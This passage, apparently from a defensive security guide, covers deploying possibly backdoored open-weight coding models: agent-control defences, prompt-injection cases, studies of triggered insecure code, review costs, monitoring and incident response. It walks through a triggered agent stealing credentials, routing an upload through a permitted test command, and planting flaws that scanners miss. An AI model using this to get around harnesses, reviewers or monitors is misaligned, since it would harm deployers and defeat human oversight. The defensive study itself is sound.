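Most experiments on agent defences test whether injected instructions can hijack a trustworthy model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. To judge whether a result also applies to a model with a backdoor, a deployer can imagine that a hostile person is writing the tool calls. A sandbox would still confine that person, who could simply ignore a request to behave.

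*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) comes closest to testing its defence in this way. In its system, ELBA, helper agents read all outside data, and fixed policies limit what the system may do. The researchers altered the helpers to carry out the attacker's instructions directly. With the policies on, none of the 735 attacks succeeded with any of the three models, compared with up to 42% with the policies off. However, the agents completed only 312 to 351 of the 735 tasks with the policies on. Some of that loss comes from the policies blocking legitimate actions, and some probably comes from the hijacked helpers not doing their jobs. The main agent was honest in this test, whereas a deployer who uses one backdoored model throughout would have no honest agent.

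Jing's system puts a gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent and the operating system. The agent describes each action in a fixed format, and the gate decides whether to allow it. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly and 7.7% with the gate. The gate wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse five or six of every 50 harmless actions, though the mix of actions in real work may differ from the benchmark's.

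The 7.7% is the share of attack cases that got through, not the chance that any particular attack will succeed. A developer that knew the deployer's gate could choose a payload of the kind that gets through, and might succeed nearly every time.

*SecureClaw* (2026) checks each action at the point where a program carries it out and gives the agent reference numbers in place of sensitive data. On two benchmarks, unauthorized actions succeeded in 0% and 0.64% of cases. On a third, private data leaked in 16 of 496 cases.

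Defences that consist of written instructions to the model look very different. *CARI* (2026) tested attacks hidden in the error messages and diagnostic advice that coding agents read as they work, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The table compares the results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| General warning in the prompt (*CARI*) | 94.7% and 66.0% | 100% and 88.7% of legitimate requests carried out |
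| Strict written policy in the prompt (*CARI*) | 6.0% and 11.3% | 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate requests carried out |
| Gate outside the model (Jing) | 7.7% | 11.1% of harmless actions refused |
| Checks where actions run (*SecureClaw*) | 0%, 0.64%, and 3.23% for leaks | 88.9% utility on the first benchmark, 77.0% without an attack on the third |
| Fixed policies in ELBA (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | 0 of 735 | 312 to 351 of 735 tasks completed |

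The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The strict written policy achieved a success rate close to Jing's, but only because both models were trying to follow it. A backdoored model has learned to produce the payload when the trigger appears in its input, and there is no reason to expect a policy in the prompt to override that. For the same reason, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is no reassurance against a backdoor.

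Another design, used in a system called CaMeL, keeps the choice of tool calls independent of the data the agent reads. One model plans the work from the user's request, and another reads the outside material but cannot call tools. This stops a trigger in a file from setting off a tool call, but a trigger in the request or the date could still affect the planning model. A deployer could use a trusted model for planning and the foreign one only for reading. The agent may then do the work less well, because the deployer gives up the foreign model's planning ability and *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that such a separation reduces what agents can do.

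### A triggered file, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a payments company asks a coding agent, built on a self-hosted Qwen model, to repair a failing test. A comment in one of the project's outside libraries contains the trigger for a backdoor in the model, which directs the agent to find credentials and upload them.

1. The agent opens the file. No control prevents this, because the file is part of the job and nobody at the company knows the trigger.

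2. The model asks for the `.env` file. The workspace copy holds a made-up password for a test database, so the agent gets nothing of value. If the real file had been there, the password would now be in the conversation, and only the later controls could keep it inside the company.

3. The model writes an upload command. The harness finds that the command isn't on the permitted list, refuses it and records the attempt. A crude payload ends here.

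4. A better-prepared payload writes the upload into a test file and then runs the project's tests, which the list permits.

5. The operating system refuses the connection, because nothing in the sandbox has network access. The upload fails whichever program attempts it.

6. Suppose an administrator had opened the network for an update and forgotten to close it. The upload would then succeed, and the thief might get the agent's own token. That token expires in 15 minutes, works only from the company's addresses and opens one repository.

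7. The agent reports that it has repaired the test and asks to merge its changes. The approver sees the changed files, including a test that tries to open a connection, and has a chance to refuse.

The earliest safeguard against password theft is removing the real password from the workspace. The source code has to stay there for the agent to work, so the network block in step 5 protects it instead. None of these controls would stop the agent from deleting its working copy, though the company can restore that from its code server. They also wouldn't stop the agent from putting a subtle flaw into the repair.

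### Failures in practice

People often give approval by habit. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports research by the security company Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, each tool asks whether to trust it, and "yes" is the default. Pressing Enter starts any helper programs that the project's files define, before the model has done anything. Only Gemini CLI listed the helpers by name. An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code and offered to open it with the helpers disabled, but Anthropic removed that option.

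Letting software approve an agent's actions has problems too. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that ran code in the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex while the two agents were checking a software library for security problems.

Over-broad tokens increase the damage from such failures. On a build server, which tests and packages code automatically, Claude Code runs without a screen and shows no trust dialog. Adversa AI showed that an outsider could propose a code change containing a malicious project file that would start a helper program when the server tested the change. The program could reach everything on the server, which may include deployment keys, signing certificates and cloud tokens. Testing outsiders' changes requires none of these, so the company should test them on a separate machine without any credentials.

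The third failure is to treat a project's configuration files as trusted. *CVE-2025-61260* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in Codex CLI. An attacker needed to get two ordinary-looking files into a project. An `.env` file told Codex to take its settings from a folder inside the project, and a settings file in that folder named a helper program to start. When a developer ran Codex in the project, Codex immediately started the helper with the developer's permissions, without asking for approval or checking the command.

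Codex also didn't recheck the command when it changed. An attacker could contribute a harmless helper, wait for the project to accept it, and replace it later. Check Point reported the flaw on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0 on August 20 by stopping `.env` files from redirecting the settings into a project.

This attack would have worked even with a trustworthy model, because the model played no part in it. But a triggered agent that can edit project files could apparently have created the same two files, and Codex would have run the helper the next time anyone started it in that project, even with a different model.

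Instruction files carry a similar risk. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software package that wrote its own `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that Codex treats as trusted. The new instructions made the agent add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little risk beyond that of the malicious package itself. That is a fair answer if the model is honest, since an attacker who can already run code has easier options. But the file is also a convenient place to put a trigger for a backdoored model, because Codex reads it routinely.

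The organization should therefore keep the harness's settings outside the project and let only administrators change them. In Claude Code, an IT department can distribute settings that users can't override. Project files can still include new helpers or instructions, but the harness should require approval of their exact contents before using them, and again whenever they change.

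## Reviewing the code the model writes

Running an agent in a sandbox doesn't keep flawed code it writes out of production, because people approve the code and release it through the normal process. Anyone who knows about the flaw can then attack the company's public servers without contacting the model, and replacing the model doesn't remove the flaw.

Every model sometimes writes insecure code, so a company needs to review the code whichever model it uses. With an untrusted model, the company also has to consider that flaws may be more common for certain customers, or that the developer may have trained the model to write them.

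### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that flaws can depend on the customer. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so its results apply to a deployer that hosts the model itself. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it generates code, and most versions of the prompt added an irrelevant phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for 30,250 prompts in total.

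Another language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers to check this judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, as mentioned earlier, when prompts had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

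Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the gap for Tibet is about 2.2 standard errors. By chance alone, about two of the 120 added phrases would look that much worse than the baseline. But those phrases would be no more likely than the others to involve topics that Chinese censors care about, so the pattern across topics is more convincing than any single figure.

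CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association may then have spread to its coding. Researchers call such spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike found that the effects were often stronger in a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, as one would expect if distillation passes on a model's flaws.

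In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that two researchers in the MATS training programme could not reproduce the result. They first ran two of the phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and had a language model grade the answers. They then tried simpler yes-or-no grading, general coding tests, and 282 prompts from a public security benchmark that uses static analysis. None of these showed a noticeable difference.

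This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, a real rise from 19% to 27% would usually not be statistically significant. The researchers' judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger phrase, which suggests that their tasks or grading differed a lot from CrowdStrike's. The researchers note that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no security background.

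### Booz Allen's test of four Chinese models

For Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consultancy asked four Chinese models and one American model to write, audit and modify software. It compared each model's vulnerability score for a neutral user with its score when the prompt said the user worked for the US government:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
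| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

The increase for DeepSeek is too small to mean much. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below the American model's. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's general conclusion that Chinese models write less secure code. That conclusion therefore rests mostly on Qwen3-Coder, which Hirundo also tested.

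Booz Allen's technical appendix shows that its data are thin. Because of refusals, the company scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. It repeated key tests up to 15 times, but most of the 2,160 possible combinations of five models, eight tasks, 27 trigger phrases and two languages had no scored run. Some prompts also differed in more than the customer. The longer "American" persona included requirements that the code meet Pentagon security standards and pass a rigorous review, while the neutral persona had no security guidance. A Chinese persona with similar wording makes a fairer comparison, but the headline figures don't use it.

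Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims or to generalize about Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in such tests. The researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers of this kind "pretty implausible". He suspects the difference is a side effect of political training and expects it to be small in practice. Booz Allen also says it has no proof of intent.

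Booz Allen told Fox News that it had used the Chinese models online, and Heim said that models used online may be more biased. The figures therefore may not hold for downloaded weights.

Ordinary sensitivity to wording could also explain part of the effect. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that a prompt's grammar and the position of its parts significantly change how often open models write insecure code. But mentioning an industry seems to matter little. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) gave the same nine kinds of programming task to six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with and without wording from eight industries such as defence, nuclear power and government. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. The study didn't mention Tibet or present the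 user as an American official, so it doesn't refute CrowdStrike's or Booz Allen's findings, but it makes a general tendency to sabotage defence or government software less likely.

Without settling the question, a deployer can leave the customer's name and location out of prompts and add them afterwards. Heim notes that an agent may still read them elsewhere, for example in the licence text at the top of a source file, so the deployer also needs to remove them from the working copy and restore them later.

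### How often trusted models write insecure code

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o by hand. The prompts made the model criticize and improve its own code, and each task invited one particular kind of flaw. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) compares several coding models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes a benchmark called BaxBench that runs real attacks on web applications written by models. The rates are:

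| Test | Model | Insecure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o | 39% |
| *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* | Codestral (Mistral, France) | 28% |
| *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* | Qwen's coding model | 27% |
| BaxBench | Various | About half of the programs that worked correctly |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Five models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba | 11.6% to 16.1% |
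| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, no added phrase | 19% |
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1, Tibet | 27.2% |

Rates can be compared directly only within a single test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 1.8% in *SecDrift* (where it wrote code for only 43% of the prompts), 19% in CrowdStrike's study and 85% in the attempted replication. In one within-test comparison, Qwen's coding model and Codestral had nearly equal rates. Code from a Western model would still need review, and even the rate for Tibet is within the range that trusted models reach on difficult tasks.

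### What automated checks catch

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. A simple tool such as Semgrep looks for patterns known to be dangerous. CodeQL turns the program into a database and can follow data through the program, for instance from a web form to a database command. Both take little enough computing to run on every change.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared the two tools' reports with their hand-checked programs. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of real code, tests two language-model scanners and the commercial product Kolega.Dev. *QLCoder* (2025) tests CodeQL on 130 publicly recorded flaws.

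| Tool and test | Flaws found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GPT-4o programs | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o programs | 54% | 52% |
| Either of the two, GPT-4o programs (calculated) | 58% | About 50% |
| CodeQL, 130 recorded flaws | 20% | 5.5% on average |
| SonarQube, *RealVuln* | 6.5% | Not comparable |
| Two language-model scanners, *RealVuln* | About 49% | About 78% |
| Kolega.Dev, *RealVuln* | 81% | 39% |

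Semgrep and CodeQL together caught 58% of the flaws. They would have caught about 70% (1 − 0.66 × 0.46) if they had missed flaws independently, but they tended to miss the same ones. A deployer that multiplies the miss rates of several checks will therefore overestimate its protection.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested scanners on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ code. They measured the chance that a vulnerable version draws more warnings than a repaired one. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the seven versions of CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep they tried scored between 0.495 and 0.526. This test is harder than scanning ordinary code because the two versions of a file are often nearly identical. Semgrep had trouble reading the code or ran out of time in 79% of cases but reported success every time. A release process should check the scanner's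 error log as well as its result, because a scan that skipped the file would otherwise count as a pass.

Secret scanning searches a code change for passwords and access keys, which have recognizable formats or look unusually random. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values directly into a payment program. The scan should run before the change enters the shared repository, because a secret deleted later remains in the version history.

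A change can also bring in outside packages, and models sometimes reference packages that don't exist. Booz Allen saw MiniMax do this six times in one answer. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware, and someone who had planted a backdoor in the model could choose the name in advance. The build system should install packages only from an internal list, at fixed versions with matching hashes, and a person should approve each addition to the list.

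### Tests, human review and a second model

Ordinary tests check whether a program does what its users want, but they reveal little about security. BaxBench successfully attacked programs that worked as intended. A company also needs tests that try to misuse the program, such as logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. People or a different model should write these tests, because the model that left out a check will probably leave out the test for it too.

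People should read every change to logins, permissions, encryption, payments, software updates and the build process itself, even when all the automated checks pass. It is hard to measure how well human review works, but there are reasons to worry about it. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 675 security-related changes that AI agents proposed. Among those from the coding tool Cursor, the code scanner Semgrep found issues in 11.1% of the changes that reviewers accepted and 20.0% of those they rejected. Reviewers seem to reject flawed changes somewhat more often, but they still accept many, although some of Semgrep's warnings will have been false.

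A second language model can read every change. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep found none of the known flaws in four web plugins, while a language model found three of them, with a detection rate of up to 63%. But performance varies widely. In *RealVuln*, one security agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found fewer than 8% of the flaws.

The second model should have a different lineage from the first. If one developer trained both, the reviewer might share the writer's blind spots, or a backdoor might make it ignore flaws the writer plants. The deployer has to check the second model's lineage as carefully as the first's, since a tool with an American name may run on Kimi, a Chinese model. It's also safer to give the reviewer the code without the first model's comments and summary, which could mislead it. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to follow "PayPal's best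 practices" when it wrote the insecure payment program. A comment could also contain a trigger or instructions for the reviewer.

Asking specific questions about the code probably works better than asking whether it is secure. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 64% of programs were secure when GPT-4o's criticism of its own code was specific, compared with 56% when it was general. This doesn't prove that specific questions lead to better code, because the model may be more specific about problems it understands.

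### Why a planted flaw can pass review

Suppose the model writes a page that lets customers download their invoices. The program checks that the customer has logged in, then returns the invoice whose number is in the web address. It never checks that the invoice belongs to that customer, so anyone with an account can download everyone's invoices by trying each number in turn.

Programmers and honest models often make this mistake. Every line in the program is correct, but the access check is missing. A scanner that looks for dangerous patterns has nothing to match, and it has no information about who may see which invoice. Even if a reviewer finds the flaw, the code doesn't show whether the model omitted the check by accident or because of a backdoor.

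Detection rates also describe accidental flaws, some of which are easier to catch than others. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of one type of flaw and 10% of another, and accidental flaws are split evenly between the two. Its overall detection rate is 50%, but a saboteur will use only the second type, so the scanner will catch only 10% of the saboteur's flaws.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's data contain such a gap. They checked by hand 90 programs from six categories in which Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, had flagged nothing, and found that 24 were vulnerable. The scanners had missed the flaw in 14 of the 15 programs from the category for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. A developer willing to plant flaws would have good reason to choose that category. Because anyone can download Semgrep and CodeQL, the developer can also train its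 model until the flaws pass both, as with backdoor scanners.

Misuse tests and human review are more reliable than scanners here because the developer doesn't know exactly what a particular company will look for. A company can increase this advantage by keeping its misuse tests private and changing them occasionally.

### The cost of review for 10,000 changes a month

Take a company whose model writes 10,000 changes a month, of which 1% (100) contain a serious flaw. This is far below the benchmark rates because most real changes touch nothing sensitive. The other assumptions are:

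- Automated checks, including a second model, flag 60% of the flawed changes and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones.
- A person spends half an hour on each flagged change and recognizes 80% of the real flaws.
- A person who reads changes without the checks takes 15 minutes each, finds half the flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound changes. Each objection, right or wrong, costs another half hour.
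- Sensitive parts of the software account for 500 changes and 40 of the 100 flaws. Reading one of these changes carefully takes an hour and finds half of the flaws that the other checks missed.

The checks flag 60 flawed changes and 990 sound ones, so people spend 525 hours on 1,050 alarms and stop 48 flaws.

| Plan | Hours a month | Serious flaws that ship |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 |
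| Automated checks, then a person for each alarm | 525 | 52 |
| A person reads every change, without the checks | About 2,770 | 50 |
| Automated checks, plus careful reading of sensitive changes | 1,025 | About 42 |

The last plan makes the best use of people's time, though finding half of the flaws that the checks miss may be optimistic, since those tend to be hard to find. It needs between six and seven full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month. Reading everything would take 17 people and let slightly more flaws through. A company that can't afford the reviewers should have the model write fewer changes.

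In the second plan, people see more than 16 false alarms for each real flaw, so they learn to dismiss alarms. If they then recognize only 40% of the real flaws they see, 76 flaws ship instead of 52.

A bias like the one CrowdStrike measured would matter about as much. If the share of flawed changes rose by the same ratio as in CrowdStrike's test, from 19% to 27.2%, there would be 143 flaws a month, and 74 would ship under the second plan. The best and worst of the five ordinary models in *SecDrift* differed by nearly the same ratio, so a company that worries about this bias should worry equally about the general quality of its coding model.

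A planted flaw is much more likely to get through review than an accidental one. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write one flaw a month, of a type that the automated checks flag 10% of the time. The second plan would stop 8% of these flaws, so about 11 of the 12 planted in a year would ship. Reviewers would have a 63% chance of catching at least one during the year (1 − 0.92¹²), but they would most likely take it for an ordinary mistake and fix it without investigating further.

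### Signs that review is failing

If reviewers handle the month's 1,050 alarms in 200 hours instead of 525, they spend about 11 minutes on each. Managers may see this as higher productivity, so the company should track the time per change and the share of alarms that reviewers dismiss, and look for approvals that take less than a minute. Very large changes also tend to get hurried reviews, because few people read 2,000 lines as carefully as 50. A size limit forces the programmer or the agent to split the work, which also makes it harder to hide a flaw among hundreds of routine edits.

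A more direct test is to put known flaws into some changes and count how many of the flaws reviewers find. With 50 such flaws a month, a detection rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is small enough to notice a collapse in the rate. The flawed changes must never reach the released product, so the release system needs a list of them that reviewers can't see.

The company should also record each flaw's type, the part of the software it was in, the customer, and the model and version that wrote the code. Flaws may cluster around one customer only because that customer's software is harder to write. To check, the company can have the model write the same programs many times with only the customer's name changed, and have a model of different lineage do the same. If only the first model writes worse code for that customer, the name is probably affecting its code.

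Reliably distinguishing a 27% flaw rate from a 19% one takes about 410 programs for each name. Booz Allen warns that buyers who run each prompt only once see a single sample of the model's behaviour. Judging the programs takes more work than generating them, so the company could begin with misuse tests that run automatically. If the difference persists, the company should stop using the model for that customer and recheck the code already shipped. It can find that code only if it recorded which model wrote each change.

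## Running the system and estimating the remaining risk

Reviewers have to keep checking code for as long as the model writes it. After launch, the organization also has to monitor what the model does, control changes to the system, and be ready to replace the model. It can judge how much risk remains, and whether a trusted model would have been cheaper, only after that work is in place.

### Logs

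The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse. Anthropic, for example, could find and ban accounts that misused Claude because the model runs on a system it oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can do this centrally for open weights. If the deployer keeps no logs, there is no record of what the model did.

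For each request, the log should include:

- the exact text the model received, including anything the chat template added;
- the full output, including any written reasoning, with the generation settings that someone would need to repeat the run;
- every tool call with its exact settings, its result, and the name of anyone who approved it;
- the hashes of the weights and template, and the version of the inference server.

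People may discover a backdoor months after it fired, so the organization should keep these logs for a year or more, as far as privacy rules allow.

### Alerts

A good alert is triggered by an event that should never happen. The inference machine has no reason to contact an outside address, so even one refused connection deserves an investigation. So does a call to a tool that isn't on the permitted list, or an attempt to read a file outside the project.

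Alerts based on "unusual" behaviour are harder to use. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month and an alert wrongly flags one action in 1,000. Staff would have to look at 1,200 false alarms a year. If a backdoor fired once in that time, they would probably dismiss the real alarm with the others.

A decoy credential avoids most of this problem. The company puts a realistic access key with no permissions in the agent's workspace and sets the cloud service to raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. No legitimate program uses the key, so false alarms are rare. The decoy can detect credential theft but not deleted files or flawed code.

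Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery wrote that almost nothing companies run today would notice a backdoor like the one it planted. That is probably true of a programmer's laptop with ordinary internet access, but a sandbox that blocks and logs outside connections would have caught the backdoor's first attempt to connect.

Better monitoring tools are in development. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, a Chinese news report, describes Cisco tools that check tool calls, and a method that Goodfire is developing with NVIDIA to recognize harmful intentions from a model's internal activity. The second approach suits deployers with open weights, who can inspect that activity, but it still has to work on backdoors that its makers didn't plant.

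### Changes that need a new approval

A company that downloads a model decides when it changes. As Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes, the weights stay fixed, but the quantization, the inference software, the prompts and the generation settings can still alter the results. Approval should therefore cover the whole setup, and the amount of rechecking should depend on the change:

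| Change | What to repeat before use |
|---|---|
| New weights, even from the same developer | Everything, starting with the legal check |
| A different quantization | File checks and behavioural tests |
| Chat template or system prompt | A line-by-line comparison, then the tests |
| Inference server | A short set of tests and the test of the network block |
| A new tool, data source or group of users | The choice of tier and the agent's permissions |

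Someone could also change the model's files without authorization. The protections against theft and tampering listed by the research organization RAND include isolated storage for weights and regular vulnerability scans of the systems that manage them. Anyone can download open weights, so here these measures matter mainly as protection against tampering.

### A replacement that works

The organization should keep a second model installed, from a different developer and lineage, and run its private tests on both. Models differ in their chat templates and tool-call formats, so an untested replacement will often fail in an agent that worked well with the original model. Using the second model for all work one day a quarter would reveal most of these problems.

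Software operators ordinarily go back to the previous version when something goes wrong, and a checklist from the security training site NHIMG includes documented steps for such a rollback. Rolling back helps if the problem is a bad template or a copy altered by a third party. It may not help if the developer planted a backdoor, because the previous version could contain it too.

### When someone suspects that a backdoor has fired

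1. Stop the agent's tools and cut the machine's remaining connections, but leave it running, because shutting it down erases evidence in memory.

2. Replace every credential the agent could have reached. The log might not show all the ones it used.

3. Move the work to the second model.

4. Search the logs for the same command, address or file in other sessions, and recheck code the model wrote for the affected product.

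5. Look for ordinary causes. An instruction hidden in a web page, an altered template or an invented address can look like a backdoor.

6. Repeat the session on a quarantine machine to look for the trigger. If the payload appears again, remove half of the input and try once more. With 20,000 tokens, about 15 rounds of halving could narrow the search to a single token.

7. Report the result to the platform, the authorities and other users of the model.

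The search in step 6 works if the trigger sits in one place, but fails if the trigger is the length of the input or a combination of two conditions in different parts of it. The search is easier if approximate versions of the trigger also set off the payload, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Step 7 can do harm if the report includes the trigger and other deployers haven't yet protected themselves. Warning them privately first and publishing the report some days later seems better.

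### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the paper sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

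Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that a system's risk depends on its use and the safeguards around the model, as well as on whether the weights are open. They want companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing can't show what a file is. They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without changing its task performance.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch after launch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, and new vulnerabilities and ways of misusing it. Retraining a model and distributing the new weights may take longer than an attacker needs to exploit a weakness. Companies should therefore layer input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, and be able to change these controls quickly.

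If a researcher publishes a phrase that triggers a backdoor in a Qwen model, the deployer can block the phrase in minutes, whereas removing the backdoor by fine-tuning would take days and might fail. The filter should also block near matches. It won't stop a second trigger that the researcher missed, so for that the deployer has to rely on limiting the model's permissions, which it can also tighten the same day.

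The guidance is a sound framework for managing models in general, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that the original developer planted. NVIDIA has promoted itself as a supporter of open models, so it has an interest in presenting their risks as manageable. The guidance is the first of several planned papers, and later ones will cover the systems built around a model.

On December 1 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others for testing models and reducing their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the same list of risks into a public safety index. The index tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests, so a model with a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates could still score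 well.

### Updates may stop

Companies usually expect a new version of their model every few months, but new versions of the leading Chinese models have become less certain. China's draft export controls, which include the thresholds described earlier, would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Large language models that officials deem "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad, according to Ding and Anderson.

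Some companies changed their releases before any rule took effect. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai still published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews and warnings to organizations whose systems had flaws.

In December DeepSeek adopted its own conditions for release. Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, citing Reuters, describes a series of risk levels with increasingly strict security requirements. If a model surpasses the world's best systems on certain risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, DeepSeek will hold it back until it has established a safety margin internally. DeepSeek had published almost all its large models until then, so the policy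 could end a dependable supply. It could also change little, because it holds back only models that lead the world on one of these risks.

Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that a company can keep running weights it has already downloaded even if the developer withdraws the model or changes its terms. But a frozen model gradually becomes less useful. It won't know about new programming libraries, and it may recommend old versions with known flaws. New inference servers may eventually stop supporting its architecture.

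The end of official updates could also push companies towards riskier choices, such as sending their data to the developer's hosted service or downloading an unofficial "updated" copy from a stranger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats tracking such variants as a main task after release. The company's plan should name a date or a test result at which it will switch to its second model. Cooley similarly recommends contingency plans for changes in licences, availability and regulation.

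The new restrictions have a small benefit. A model with weaker hacking skills can do less damage if a trigger turns it against its owner, although stealing a password file takes almost no skill.

### Every safeguard against the four routes

In the table, "closes" means the safeguard almost eliminates the route if the deployer sets it up correctly. "Reduces" can mean anything from a small gain to a large one. The last column gives the strength of the evidence.

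| Safeguard | Loading | Network | Generated code | Agent actions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only use, without tools | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Closes | Strong: a model without tools can't act |
| Hash and signature check | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Strong for altered copies; no help against the developer |
| Safetensors, vetted loading code, patched server | Closes | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Strong, apart from undiscovered flaws |
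| Reading the chat template | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Strong, but only for backdoors in the template |
| Backdoor scanner | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Weak: tested on backdoors that researchers planted |
| Fine-tuning | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Weak: results range from no effect to removal |
| Text distillation into a trusted student | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Moderate: consistent results, but on small models |
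| No outbound connections for the model or its tools | Reduces | Closes | Does nothing | Reduces | Strong: a tester can check it directly |
| Sandbox, narrow permissions, no real secrets | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Reduces | Moderate: large effects, mostly with honest models |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Does nothing | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Weak: people approve out of habit |
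| Code review and scanning | Does nothing | Does nothing | Reduces | Does nothing | Moderate for accidental flaws, weak for planted ones |
| Logs, alerts and a response plan | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Weak: few direct tests |

"Closes" in the network column doesn't cover leaks through the model's own answers, which the application has to prevent.

The generated-code column has no "closes" at all. A company that wants to close that route has to stop using the model's code.

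### An estimate for a coding agent

For a triggered agent to steal credentials or destroy data, five things have to happen. A backdoor has to exist, its trigger has to arrive, the payload has to survive any retraining, the agent's permissions have to allow the harm, and nobody must notice in time. Multiplying the chance of each, given the ones before it, gives the yearly risk:

P(harm) = P(exists) × P(arrives) × P(survives) × P(permitted) × P(unnoticed)

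All the inputs below are illustrative. The last column shows the expected number of harmful activations a year per 100,000 such deployments if the company applies only the safeguard in that row.

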